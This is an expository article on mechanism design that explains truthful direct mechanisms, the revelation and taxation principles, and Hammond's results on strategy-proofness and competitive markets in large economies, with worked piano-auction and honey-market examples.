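# Menus and truthful mechanisms: the results of Hammond and Rochet and their extensions

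## What are a mechanism, a truthful report and a menu?

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that studies how to write the rules of a sale, an auction, a vote or a tax when the people under the rules know things that the rule-writer does not. A seller does not know what a buyer would pay, and a tax authority sees incomes but not abilities. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, defined a mechanism in 1960 as a system of communication in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. An auction is a mechanism under this definition, and so is a price tag in a shop, where the only messages are "yes" and "no". In 1972 Hurwicz added incentive compatibility, the property that nobody gains by misstating private information. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background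 paper to the Nobel award that Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, traces the field from these two ideas.

The simplest interesting case has one seller and one buyer. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* page on the same award calls them Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who may want to buy it. Suppose Erika settles on a price of 600 euros. She can post this price and let Peter decide. Or she can ask Peter what the piano is worth to him, after promising that he will get it for exactly 600 euros if he names 600 or more, and that there will be no sale if he names less. If Peter answers honestly, the two procedures have the same result whatever the piano is worth to him. He has no reason to lie. Exaggerating can change the result only by making him pay 600 euros for something worth less to him, and understating can change it only by making him miss a piano he would gladly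 have bought at that price.

Many natural rules lack this property. Suppose Erika and Peter name prices simultaneously and, if his is higher, trade at the midpoint. Erika names 400, and the piano is worth 1,000 to Peter. If he names 1,000, he pays 700 and gains 300. If he names 500, he pays 450 and gains 550. His report now affects the price he pays, whereas under the 600-euro rule it determined only whether he bought. Erika, in turn, is tempted to overstate her value. In equilibrium, where each person's message is the best reply to the other's behaviour, these misreports prevent some trades that would benefit both. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000, they trade only when Peter values the piano at least 250 euros more than Erika does, even in the best equilibrium.

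### Types, payments and the truth-telling inequality

Economists call an agent's private information its type and usually write it θ. Peter's type is what he would pay for the piano. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, gives two reasons why such a value might be private. A bidder for a painting may know better than the others how much he enjoys looking at it, or whether it is an old master or a copy. A bidder who learned a rival's type would revise his own valuation if the private information concerned quality, but not if it concerned taste. The theory of menus mostly starts from the case of taste, in which an agent's own type determines how it ranks the possible results.

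A result has two parts. The outcome is what happens apart from money: who gets the piano, which bundle of goods the buyer takes home, whether a town builds a bridge. The payment is the money the agent hands over. An agent has quasi-linear utility if its utility is the value of the outcome minus the money paid,

u = v(θ, a) − p,

where a is the outcome, v(θ, a) is its value in euros to an agent of type θ, and p is the payment. This is an assumption of some weight. It means that Peter's valuation of the piano does not shrink as he gets poorer, so that a euro counts the same to him at any level of wealth. Myerson adds that bidders are neutral towards risk, so that an even chance of getting a piano worth 800 is worth 400. Much of what economists can do with truthful mechanisms depends on quasi-linearity, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences judges that outside such settings dominant-strategy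 mechanisms, the most robust kind of truthful mechanism, can achieve little.

In a direct mechanism each agent simply reports a type, and the mechanism maps the reports to outcomes and payments. Erika's question-and-promise is one; her price tag is not, because Peter answers it with a yes or a no. Write f(θ) for the whole result, outcome and payment together, that follows the report θ. The part of f that settles who gets what, leaving out the money, is the allocation rule. With one agent, a direct mechanism is incentive compatible, or truthful, if

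u(θ, f(θ)) ≥ u(θ, f(θ′)) for every θ and every θ′.

θ is the agent's true type and θ′ is any other type it could claim to have. The left side is the agent's payoff from reporting truthfully, and the right side is its payoff from claiming to be θ′. The first θ is the same on both sides because a lie changes what Peter receives and pays but not how much he values the piano. The sign is ≥, so telling the truth only has to be at least as good as every lie. The inequality must hold for every pair of types, so if Peter's value could be any of 100 figures, there are 9,900 conditions.

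A slightly richer sale illustrates the inequality. Erika now offers Peter three options: nothing at no charge, an even chance of the piano for 250, or the piano for certain at 600. This is a menu, a set of priced options that the buyer chooses from and that his own report cannot change. *Bundling Complements* (2026) defines the term this way, with each option a lottery over bundles of goods at a stated price. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (2026) treats a posted price p as the shortest useful menu, with the two options (1, p) and (0, 0), where the first number is the chance of getting the good. The table gives Peter's utility from each of Erika's three options.

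| Value of the piano to Peter | Nothing, for 0 | Even chance, for 250 | Piano for certain, for 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | −100 | −300 |
| 600 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 800 | 0 | 150 | 200 |

Peter does best with nothing if his value is below 500, with the even chance if it is between 500 and 700, and with the certain piano if it is above 700. At exactly 500 or 700, he is indifferent between the two neighbouring options. Erika can therefore run the same sale as a direct mechanism, by asking Peter for his value and giving him the option that the table marks as best for that value. A false report can only get him another payoff in his own row of the table, and none is higher than the one he gets by telling the truth. *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* (2026) states the truth-telling condition in this form, requiring the buyer's payoff to equal the most he could get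 from any report. The taxation principle is the theorem that every truthful mechanism, not just Erika's, amounts to a choice from a menu.

A seller cannot usually force anyone to buy, so economists also require that no type end up worse off than it would be by staying away. This is called the participation constraint, or individual rationality. A buyer who stays away gets no good and pays no money, so the constraint is u(θ, f(θ)) ≥ 0. Truthfulness does not guarantee it. If Erika could make Peter take the piano for 600 euros whatever he reported, he would have no reason to lie, but with a value of 300 he would lose 300 euros. If the menu includes the option of getting nothing and paying nothing, a buyer who picks his best option never falls below zero, so the constraint holds. Sellers' menus in the literature routinely contain this option; *Improved Mechanisms and Prophet Inequalities for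 Graphical Dependencies* (2024) includes it without listing it. A tax schedule is also a menu, but a taxpayer may not walk away from it.

### When other people report too

With several agents, what Peter gets may depend on what his rivals report, and the truth-telling condition needs a decision about how to treat them. Write θᵢ for the type of agent i and θ₋ᵢ for the types of everyone else. The demanding version, which Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives in its general form, is

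uᵢ(θᵢ, f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(θᵢ, f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ)) for every agent i, every θᵢ and θᵢ′, and every θ₋ᵢ.

Honesty is then a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others report. Economists call such a mechanism strategy-proof, and this is what "truthful" and "incentive compatible" will mean here unless qualified. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. For each bidder, the highest rival bid works like Erika's price tag, because the bidder doesn't know it in advance but can't change it by bidding differently. *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare* (2026) likewise lets a posted price depend on the other buyers' reports but never on the buyer's own, and an honest buyer then buys exactly when the price is no higher than the buyer's value.

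The weaker version, called Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires honesty to be best only on average. Each agent assigns probabilities to the others' types, expects them to report honestly, and compares expected utilities. Suppose two bidders have values equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1,000, and the bidder with the higher report wins and pays half of that report. A bidder with value 800 who reports it wins with probability 0.8 and then gains 400, for an expected gain of 320. If he reports 600, he gains 500 with probability 0.6, for an expected gain of 300. If he reports 1,000, he is sure to win but gains only 300. In general, a bidder with value v who reports r has an expected gain of (r/1,000)(v − r/2), which is largest at r = v. But honesty is not dominant, because if the bidder with value 800 knew that his rival had reported 100, he would do better to report 101 and pay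 about 50 than to report 800 and pay 400.

Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, proved that one can implement a rule truthfully in the Bayesian sense under all possible beliefs if and only if one can implement it truthfully in dominant strategies. The half-report auction contains the idea of the proof. If a lie benefits an agent against some combination of other people's types, then it benefits the agent in expectation when he is certain of facing that combination. A designer who relies on the Bayesian version therefore has to know what the agents believe about one another, while one who uses dominant strategies need only assume basic self-interest.

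Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that among mechanisms that don't use chance, only trivial ones can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever the players' preferences. Dasgupta and his colleagues pointed to two ways in which economists had got round this result to find useful strategy-proof mechanisms. One is to restrict preferences, for instance to quasi-linear ones. The other, which Hammond had worked out in a separate 1979 paper, is to look at economies so large that no single person's lie can noticeably change the overall result.

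### The revelation principle

Most real institutions are not direct mechanisms. People haggle, bid in rounds, fill in forms and bluff, and their messages can be arbitrarily complicated. But for any equilibrium of any mechanism, some truthful direct mechanism produces the same results. This is the revelation principle, and it means that a seller looking for the best mechanism only has to search among the truthful direct ones. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Gibbard with the first version, in 1973, and lists several researchers who independently extended it to the Bayesian case later in the decade, including Myerson and, jointly, Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin.

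The proof is short. Take any mechanism and one of its equilibria. Let g be the rule that turns messages into results, and let s(θ) be the message that an agent of type θ sends in that equilibrium. Now build a direct mechanism in which the designer asks for the type, works out the message that this type would have sent, and applies the old rule to it, so that f(θ) = g(s(θ)). An agent of type θ who reports θ′ receives g(s(θ′)). But the agent could have had that result in the original mechanism too, by sending s(θ′), and preferred to send s(θ). Hence

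u(θ, f(θ)) = u(θ, g(s(θ))) ≥ u(θ, g(s(θ′))) = u(θ, f(θ′)),

which is the truth-telling inequality. Myerson's gloss is that a bidder who could gain by lying to the seller in the new mechanism could already have gained in the old one by "lying to himself". With several agents the argument runs in the same way, on average over the others' types if the original equilibrium was Bayesian, and for every combination of the others' reports if the original strategies were dominant.

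This construction produces the half-report auction. In an ordinary first-price auction, the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays it. With two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, each bids half of his value in equilibrium. If a clerk asks each bidder for his value and submits half of it as the bid, neither bidder gains by misreporting his value when the other reports truthfully.

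The principle guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium of the new mechanism, but there may be others. Dasgupta and his colleagues constructed a game for two players with three strategies each, in which every dominant choice led to an acceptable result. In the direct version, each player has only two possible reports. Honesty is dominant, but one lie is also dominant because of a tie in the players' preferences. If both players tell it, they get a result that the designer wanted to avoid, even though another available result would be better for at least one of them and no worse for the other. This problem cannot arise when no agent is ever indifferent between two results.

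The other, larger gap is that the revelation principle narrows the search to direct mechanisms that satisfy the truth-telling inequality but does not show what they look like. A designer may have an allocation rule in mind, such as giving the piano to Peter with a probability that rises with his value, and still not know whether any payments would make him report honestly, or how to find them without checking every pair of types.

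Hammond's 1979 paper and Jean-Charles Rochet's 1987 paper largely answered whether every truthful mechanism is a menu and which allocation rules prices can make truthful. The extensions concern how much of the answer still holds when utility is not linear in money, when several agents' menus must be compatible, when several sellers compete for the same buyer, or when the buyers are real people who may not see that answering a question and choosing from a price list are equivalent.

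## Why can every truthful mechanism be run as a menu?

Erika's price tag and her question-and-promise led to the same sale, and her three-option menu worked equally well as a direct mechanism. The taxation principle extends this to all truthful mechanisms. A direct mechanism is truthful if and only if, for any reports by the other agents, each agent has a menu that its own report cannot change and always receives an option from that menu that is best for the type it reports. The name comes from public finance, where a government that cannot observe people's abilities can publish a tax schedule and let each person choose an income and pay the tax on it. Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, trace the principle to Hammond's 1979 paper and its name to a 1981 work by Guesnerie.

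### The proof in both directions

Take one agent and hold everyone else's reports fixed, so that the result f(θ) depends only on the agent's own report θ.

Start from a menu. Let M be a set of options that does not depend on the agent's report, and let f(θ) be a best option in M for type θ. An agent of type θ who claims to be θ′ gets f(θ′), which is the best option for somebody else. But f(θ′) is also in M, and for type θ nothing in M is better than f(θ). Hence

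u(θ, f(θ)) ≥ u(θ, f(θ′)),

which is the truth-telling inequality. The argument fails if the report can change the menu. Suppose Erika worries about losing a sale and cuts the price of the piano from 600 to 500 euros for anyone who reports a value below 600. She still gives each buyer whichever is better at his price, buying or not buying. If the piano is worth 800 to Peter, he now reports 550 and saves 100 euros.

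For the other direction, start from a truthful mechanism and collect everything that the agent could obtain by some report:

M = { f(θ′) : θ′ is a possible type }.

The agent's report cannot change M, because M contains the results of all possible reports. Every option x in M is f(θ′) for some θ′, so the truth-telling inequality gives u(θ, f(θ)) ≥ u(θ, x) for every x in M. An honest agent therefore receives a best option from the menu M. If Peter's value could be any of 100 figures, truthfulness imposes 9,900 conditions, one for each pairing of a true value with a false report. Together they require the mechanism to give Peter a best option from the same menu at each of the 100 values.

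The proof uses neither money nor any particular form of utility. Novikov gives a version that Burkov and Enaleev published in 1985, in the Soviet theory of active systems. It covers organisations in which a central authority asks its subordinates for information and assigns each of them a plan. Burkov's idea was to give each subordinate the plan that is best for it according to its own report, so that it has no reason to distort the report. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) likewise proves that a procedure for assigning applicants to institutions is strategy-proof exactly when each applicant always gets her favourite institution from her menu. For example, if pupils take turns choosing schools in a random order, a pupil's menu is the list of schools that still have a free place when her turn comes.

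### One price for each outcome

With quasi-linear utility the menu takes a more familiar form. An option is now a pair (a, p) of an outcome and a payment, and in principle the set M could contain the same outcome at two different payments. Truthfulness excludes this. Suppose that types θ and θ′ both get outcome a, but θ pays p and θ′ pays a smaller amount p′. An agent of type θ who claims to be θ′ still gets a, and gains

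(v(θ, a) − p′) − (v(θ, a) − p) = p − p′ > 0.

The agent's value for a cancels, so the agent gains from the lie whatever that value is. A truthful mechanism therefore has a single price pₐ for each outcome a, and M is a price list.

Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* splits truthfulness into two conditions. An agent's payment may depend on its report only through the outcome, and the outcome must maximise v(θ, a) − pₐ over all the outcomes that the agent can reach by some report. Dobzinski's *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2018) gives an infinite price to every outcome that the agent cannot reach, so the menu can list all outcomes without the agent ever wanting an unavailable one.

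An infinite price is more than the argument needs. Werning, in *Notes on Tax Implementation*, looks for all the menus that lead each type to choose the result it gets under a given truthful rule. The smallest is M itself. The largest contains every option that no type strictly prefers to its own result,

{ x : u(θ, x) ≤ u(θ, f(θ)) for every θ },

and any set between the two also works, provided that an indifferent agent takes its intended option. Erika's smallest menu has nothing for 0, an even chance of the piano for 250 and the certain piano for 600. She could add a quarter chance at any price from 125 upwards. At 125, a buyer who values the piano at 500 would get zero from the quarter chance, which is also what he gets from the even chance or from nothing, and buyers with any other value would do strictly better with one of the old options. By the same calculation, she could add a three-quarters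 chance at 425 or more.

The choice of menu matters to a tax authority. The smallest menu amounts to an infinite tax on any income that the authority expects no one to earn. Werning shows that the largest menu gives a tax schedule without jumps if utility is continuous.

Dobzinski shows that we can also assume a seller of several goods never charges less for a bundle than for part of it. If Erika asks 600 for the piano alone and 550 for the piano with its stool, nobody who regards the stool as harmless will buy the piano alone. She can lower the price of the piano alone to 550 without changing what anyone gets, as long as indifferent buyers still take both.

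### Auctions as price lists

Suppose a bidder takes part in a sealed-bid auction where the highest rival report is 7. The table gives his result for three possible reports under three rules. All three rules award the object to the highest report, but the winner pays the second-highest report under one, his own report under another and nothing under the last.

| Bidder's report | Second-price auction | First-price auction | No payment |
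|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | lose, pay 0 | lose, pay 0 | lose, pay 0 |
| 8 | win, pay 7 | win, pay 8 | win, pay 0 |
| 10 | win, pay 7 | win, pay 10 | win, pay 0 |

In a second-price auction where the highest competing bid is 7, the bidder's menu is to win and pay 7, or lose and pay nothing. He prefers to win if his value is 10, for a gain of 3, and to lose if it is 5. The auction gives him the option he prefers when he reports honestly, since he wins if his report is above 7 and loses if it is below. The auction is therefore truthful by the first half of the proof. Nisan's direct proof considers separately the winning and losing bidders who report too much or too little, and the menu replaces these cases with one choice between two options.

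A first-price auction becomes a direct mechanism if the auctioneer asks each bidder for his value and charges the winner the amount he reported. If the highest rival report is 7, a bidder can win at 8, at 10 or at any other price above 7, depending on his report. Winning therefore has no single price, as a menu requires, and the auction cannot be truthful. A bidder with a value of 10 wins but gains nothing if he reports 10, whereas he gains 2 if he reports 8.

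The rule without payments does have one price per outcome, since winning and losing both cost 0. But when the object is worth 5 to the bidder and he says so, he loses. Winning at a price of 0 would give him 5, so he will exaggerate. A truthful rule must therefore have a single price for each outcome and also give each agent its best option at those prices.

Menus have more entries when there are several goods. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction, chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the loss that its presence causes the others. With two bidders, Dobzinski notes, the price of a bundle S to one of them is v(all goods) − v(all goods except S), where v is the other's valuation. If Peter's rival values the piano at 500, the stool at 50 and the two together at 600, then Peter's menu is the piano for 550,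 the stool for 100, both for 600 or nothing for 0. If Peter values the piano at 700, the stool at 80 and both at 740, he would gain 150 from the piano alone and 140 from the pair, so he takes the piano and leaves the stool to the rival. The total value is then 750, more than any other division would give.

### Ties, and menus without a best option

A menu determines the agent's utility, but it doesn't determine the outcome when the agent is indifferent between options. If Erika posts a price of 600 and the piano is worth exactly 600 to Peter, she can sell it to him or keep it, and he has no reason to lie in either case. In *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, Dughmi, Han and Nisan (2018) study a seller facing a single buyer and break every such tie in favour of the higher price, which suits a seller who wants revenue.

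With several agents, ties can make a mechanism complicated even if its menus are simple. Suppose a player's menu offers every bundle of goods for free, and he values none of the goods. Any bundle is then a best option for him, and which one he gets can depend on the other players' valuations in any way the designer likes. Dobzinski constructs a mechanism for two players in which a single bit is enough to identify the menu a player faces, yet the players must exchange a number of bits exponential in the number of goods to work out who gets what, entirely because of how ties are broken. Many truthful mechanisms can therefore share the same list of prices and differ only in what they give to indifferent agents.

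The step from menu to mechanism also assumes that the set of options contains a best one, and some sets don't. For example, in a first-price auction where the highest rival bid is 7, a bidder who may bid any amount and loses ties can win at any price above 7 but not at 7 itself. If he values the item at more than 7, he has no best option, because for every winning price there is a slightly lower one. Such a set is not closed, because it contains options arbitrarily close to winning at 7 but not that option itself.

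A menu built from a truthful mechanism always contains a best option for each type θ, because the outcome of reporting honestly, f(θ), is that option. If utility is continuous, the designer can also add any missing limits of menu options without giving any agent a reason to choose differently, because a limit of options that are no better than f(θ) is also no better than f(θ).

*Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* (2026) proves that menus are closed in a model where each agent receives a share and has an ideal share. That is, with the other agents' reports fixed, the set of shares an agent can get under a strategy-proof rule contains its limit points. An agent who wants as little as possible gets the smallest share in the set, an agent who wants as much as possible gets the largest, and an agent whose ideal share is available gets it. The set may still have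 gaps. If an agent can get only up to 2 units or at least 4, and its ideal is 3, it gets 2 or 4, whichever it prefers.

### How other people's reports shape the menu

In a mechanism with several agents, an agent's menu can depend on what the others report. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) illustrates this with a vote between Yes and No. If the other voters' reports settle the result, a voter's menu contains only that result, and if the others are evenly split, it contains both. A voter with a one-item menu has nothing to gain from lying, because no report can change the result. The work treats the menu as a measure of the freedom a mechanism gives an agent.

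An agent cannot influence the others' reports in a direct mechanism with simultaneous reports, but it can in an auction with several rounds, so the taxation principle needs a more careful statement there. Suppose Peter bids first and in public, one rival answers, and the higher bidder wins at the lower bid. The rival plans to bid 900 if Peter bids 1,000 or more and nothing otherwise. If the piano is worth 1,000 to Peter, he wins it for 900 by bidding honestly and for nothing by bidding 999, so his price depends on his own bid.

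No honest bidder would follow this plan, since a bidder's value for the piano does not depend on what Peter bids. Ron and colleagues therefore use a weaker notion of truthfulness, ex-post equilibrium, which requires honesty to be each bidder's best strategy whatever the others' values are, provided the others act honestly on those values. Dobzinski proves the one-price argument for this notion. Peter faces a fixed price list for each value the rival might have, and he cannot change the rival's value.

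The proof shows that a menu exists but, as Dobzinski points out, it doesn't show how to find one. Someone who followed the proof literally would have to work out the result of every report the agent could make, and with 30 goods there are more than a billion possible bundles to price.

### Menus of averages

Erika can also produce the same three options as her menu by tossing a coin and posting a price of 500 euros on heads and 700 on tails. A buyer who values the piano at less than 500 never buys. One with a value between 500 and 700 buys only on heads, so he has an even chance of getting the piano and pays 250 on average. One with a value above 700 always buys and pays 600 on average.

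The two sales differ in whether a buyer can gain by learning the random outcome early. If Peter values the piano at 800 and learns before choosing that he would win the lottery, he should take the even chance for 250 instead of paying 600. Learning the result of the coin toss before he reports his value would not help him, because honesty is best at either posted price. Nisan calls the coin-toss version truthful in the universal sense, and a menu of lotteries truthful in expectation. Truthfulness in expectation also assumes that buyers are risk-neutral.

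The Bayesian form of the taxation principle applies the same averaging to the other agents' reports. Return to the auction with two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1,000, and suppose that the rival is honest. In a second-price auction, a bidder who reports r wins with probability r/1,000. When he wins, he pays r/2 on average, because the losing report is equally likely to lie anywhere below r. In the half-report auction, he wins with the same probability and pays exactly r/2. If q = r/1,000 is the chance of winning, the expected payment in both auctions is

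q · r/2 = 500q².

Both auctions therefore offer the same averaged menu, in which a bidder can buy any chance q of winning for an expected payment of 500q². A bidder with value v maximises vq − 500q² by choosing q = v/1,000, which is the chance an honest report gives him. Each auction raises about 333 on average.

Only the second-price auction, however, has a menu for each report of the rival. In the half-report auction the winner pays half of his own report, so the price of winning varies with his report even when the rival's report is fixed. Truthful reporting is therefore not a dominant strategy there.

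Economists call these averages interim quantities, because they describe a bidder's prospects when he knows his own type but not the others'. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) writes the expected utility of a bidder with value v who bids b as v·x(b) − p(b), where x(b) is the interim chance of winning and p(b) the interim payment. Each bid selects a pair (x(b), p(b)), and both directions of the proof work with these pairs as the options. This assumes that a bidder's own value gives him no information about his rivals' values. Otherwise bidders with different values would expect different chances and payments from the same bid, so they would not be choosing from the same list.

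*Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms* (2025) notes that a seller can convert any truthful Bayesian mechanism into one that directly charges each report its interim (expected) payment, without changing any bidder's expected utility. In the example, a bidder who reports 800 would pay 320 whether he wins or loses. His expected gain is still 320, but one time in five he pays and gets nothing, so participation is worthwhile only on average.

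A designer can also write the averaged menu first and then look for an auction that delivers it. *Settling the Competition Complexity of Additive Buyers over Independent Items* (2024) offers each bidder, among other options, any single item with interim probability a for an interim price of aT, where T is a fixed amount. It sets the probabilities low enough for the auction to honour every bidder's choice, because such promises can conflict. If Erika promised two bidders a chance of 0.8 each, she would need 1.6 pianos on average. *Mechanism Design via the Interim Relaxation* (2024) notes that it is not straightforward to tell whether any mechanism can deliver a given set of interim chances. Ordinary menus raise the same difficulty, since two buyers may both want the one piano at a price of 400. The taxation principle does not resolve this because it treats one agent at a time.

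The principle also does not identify which allocation rules prices can make truthful. For some rules, no such prices exist. For example, Erika cannot sell the piano only to buyers who value it at less than 500, because any price that attracts a buyer who values it at 400 also attracts one who values it at 900.

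## What did Hammond prove about large economies?

The taxation principle treats one agent at a time and takes everyone else's reports as given. Peter Hammond's paper "Straightforward Individual Incentive Compatibility in Large Economies" (1979) applied the idea to a whole economy with so many people that no single report affects what anybody else can get. Hammond writes in *Abstracts of Articles and Research Papers* that the truthful mechanisms in such an economy are exactly those that let each agent choose from a set that doesn't depend on the agent's own characteristics. He adds that, under further conditions, competitive markets are the only efficient mechanism among them.

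### An economy too large for one report to matter

Hammond studied exchange economies, in which people arrive with goods and the mechanism determines what each person gives up and receives. A person's net trade lists the amounts of each good he receives as positive numbers and the amounts he gives up as negative numbers. His type consists of his preferences and the trades he is able to make. Net trades must balance, averaging zero for each good across the whole economy.

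Suppose each villager owns 10 jars of honey, and villagers differ in how much they like it. To a villager of type θ, x jars are worth θx − x²/2 euros, so at a price of p euros a jar he wants to end up with θ − p jars. The market clears when villagers want 10 jars each on average, so the price is the average type minus 10. If the average type is 30, the price is 20 euros, and a villager of type 40 wants 20 jars and buys 10 more for 200 euros.

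Suppose an official asks for everyone's type, computes this price and carries out the trades. Peter's type is 40, and the others' average is 30. In a village of ten, an honest report from Peter raises the average to 31 and the price to 21. Peter can lower the price by understating his taste for honey, but he then gets fewer jars than he wants at that price. His best report in a village of n people is 30 + 10n/(n + 1).

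| Number of villagers | Peter's best report | His gain from lying, in euros |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.67 | 4.17 |
| 10 | 39.09 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 39.90 | 0.005 |

The gain falls roughly as 50/n². Roberts and Postlewaite proved a more general result, which Novikov recounts. Reporting one's true demand is generally not the best reply in a finite market, but the gain from any other report tends to zero as copies of the same people join the economy.

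A continuum economy, the limiting case, has as many agents as there are points on a line. Each agent is a zero share of the total, so one report changes neither the average nor any other statistic. Robert Aumann, who brought the model into the theory of markets in 1964, compared it to how physicists treat a fluid as continuous although it consists of molecules. Hammond (1998), in *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies*, interprets it as the limit of ever larger random samples of people from one population.

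The function f(ν, i, θ) gives the net trade that person i receives by reporting type θ when reports across the economy have distribution ν. The label i stands for what the authority can observe about a person, such as date of birth. Hammond (2004), in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, calls the mechanism strategy-proof if a person of type θ always likes f(ν, i, θ) at least as much as f(ν, i, θ′), for every θ′ whose trade he can carry out. For example, a villager without honey cannot pass himself off as someone who delivers ten jars. The distribution ν is the same in both trades because one person's lie does not change it.

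In a finite economy, a lie changes the distribution ν, so the trades a mechanism prescribes for one distribution limit those it can prescribe for another. In a continuum it does not, so the designer can choose the trades for each distribution separately. Córdoba and Hammond (1998), in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*, give this independence as the reason continuum economies have so many truthful mechanisms.

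### The set from which each person chooses

Hammond proved that f is strategy-proof if and only if, for each person i and each distribution ν, there is a set of trades Bᵢ(ν) that does not depend on i's type and from which f always gives i the best trade he can carry out.

The proof is the same as for a single agent, with the distribution ν in place of the other agents' reports. This works because i's report doesn't affect ν. If i always gets its best trade in a set Bᵢ(ν), telling the truth is optimal, because a lie can only get i another trade in that set. Conversely, if telling the truth is always optimal, such a set exists, because Hammond can take Bᵢ(ν) to be all the trades that i could get by reporting some type.

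In the honey village with ten villagers, Peter can in effect buy t jars for (20 + t/9)t euros, because a larger purchase pushes up the price. An honest report gets him 9 jars for 189 euros, but he would rather have about 8.2 jars for 171. The mechanism doesn't give him the best trade on his price list, so it isn't truthful. With a continuum of villagers, he can buy any number of jars at 20 euros each, and the 10 jars he gets by reporting honestly are his best choice.

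Many other sets would also work. The official could limit each person's purchases to 5 jars, or pay everyone over 65 a pension and charge everyone else the cost. Hammond notes that most pension schemes work this way, since the budget depends on a date of birth that the authority can check. The trades that people choose must still balance, so the official can't set the prices and payments arbitrarily.

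Hammond's 1998 paper also addresses a difficulty that he credits to Roger Guesnerie. Suppose the labels are positions along a street and types change smoothly from one house to the next. The authority can then infer a person's type from his neighbours' reports, assign him a trade without using his own report, and punish him if that report disagrees. If everyone else is honest, he will be honest too, even though the authority chose the trade for its own purposes and left him no choice. Hammond excludes such schemes by assuming that each person's type is drawn independently at random, so the authority cannot infer it from his neighbours' types.

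### Why efficiency can leave only competitive markets

An allocation is Pareto efficient if no other feasible allocation would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Under mild conditions, a competitive equilibrium is efficient, even if the authority moves wealth between people before they trade at common prices. Under the assumptions of Hammond's second result, an anonymous truthful mechanism, meaning one that ignores labels, can be efficient only if it gives the competitive equilibrium without these transfers.

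The honey economy contains the reason. An efficient allocation must leave everyone with the same value for one more jar, or two villagers could gain by trading. Let that common value be 20 euros. Each person then ends up with θ − 20 jars, as he would by trading at a price of 20, but the authority might add a payment w(θ) that depends on the reported type. A villager of type θ who claims to be θ′ gets an amount of honey that doesn't suit him, which costs him (θ′ − θ)²/2 euros, and he receives w(θ′) instead of w(θ). Honesty therefore requires

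w(θ′) − w(θ) ≤ (θ′ − θ)²/2 for all types θ and θ′.

If the only types are 25 and 35, their payments can differ by as much as 50 euros. If there are also types at every whole number in between, the largest possible difference is ten steps of 0.50, or 5 euros. With types at every tenth it is 0.50 euros, and if every value between 25 and 35 is a possible type, it is zero. Someone who lies slightly gets goods that suit them almost as well, so even a small difference in payment between neighbouring types makes lying worthwhile. All types must therefore receive the same payment, which must be zero because payments balance across the economy.

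The proof of Hammond's general theorem follows the same steps. Efficiency gives common prices, truthfulness makes wealth at these prices independent of type, anonymity makes it independent of the label, and balance makes it zero. The theorem requires technical conditions on preferences and a smooth domain of types, in which a path of gradually changing types connects any two types. Hammond's 1979 statement was not quite right. Champsaur and Laroque extended and corrected it in 1981 and 1982, and Hammond partly corrected it himself in 1987.

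The theorem also holds without anonymity if nobody may end up worse off than by not trading and if, for every price, some people would not want to trade at it. In the honey economy, villagers of type 30 want to keep exactly 10 jars at a price of 20. If the official charged a group of villagers 5 euros each, its members of type 30 would be worse off than if they had not traded. The official therefore cannot charge any group, which leaves no money to give to another.

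Hammond's counterexample for a non-smooth domain has two types, scholars and prodigals. Scholars receive more books, prodigals receive more conspicuous consumption, and neither type prefers the other's bundle. The allocation is efficient even though it transfers wealth from scholars to prodigals. The same can happen with honey. Suppose half the villagers have type 25 and half have type 35, and the official offers two trades, to sell or to buy 5 jars for 110 euros. The table gives each type's utility.

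| Type | Sell 5 jars for 110 | Keep 10 jars | Buy 5 jars for 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 222.5 | 200 | 152.5 |
| 35 | 272.5 | 300 | 302.5 |

Each type prefers a different trade. After trading, everyone values one more jar at 20 euros, so the result is efficient. But the buyers have paid 10 euros more than the competitive total of 100 euros, and the sellers have received that extra 10. A market price of 22 euros per jar would not produce these trades either, because the sellers would want to sell 7 jars and the buyers would want only 3.

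### What secret trades rule out

The two-trade menu fails if people can trade with each other afterwards. Erika, whose type is 35, claims to be of type 25 and sells 5 jars for 110 euros. She then buys one jar from each of ten neighbours for 21 euros. Each neighbour values the jar at 20.50 euros, so all ten gain. Erika ends up with the same 15 jars as if she had told the truth, but has spent 100 euros instead of 110.

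Hammond (1987), in *Markets as Constraints*, requires mechanisms to be multilaterally incentive compatible, meaning that no individual can gain by lying and no finite group can gain by combining false reports with hidden trades among its members. Hammond (1998) credits Gale and Guesnerie with similar ideas from the early 1980s. A mechanism meets this requirement if everyone can buy and sell all goods at the same linear prices, meaning a fixed price per unit, and the authority gives the same budget to people it can't tell apart.

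For the proof, suppose that every member of a group prefers the trade he gets by lying, plus his side trade, to the trade he gets honestly. The trade he gets by lying is in his budget set, but the two together are not, or he would have chosen them. Each member's side trade must therefore have a positive value at the common prices. But the side trades cancel out within the group, so their total value is zero, which is a contradiction.

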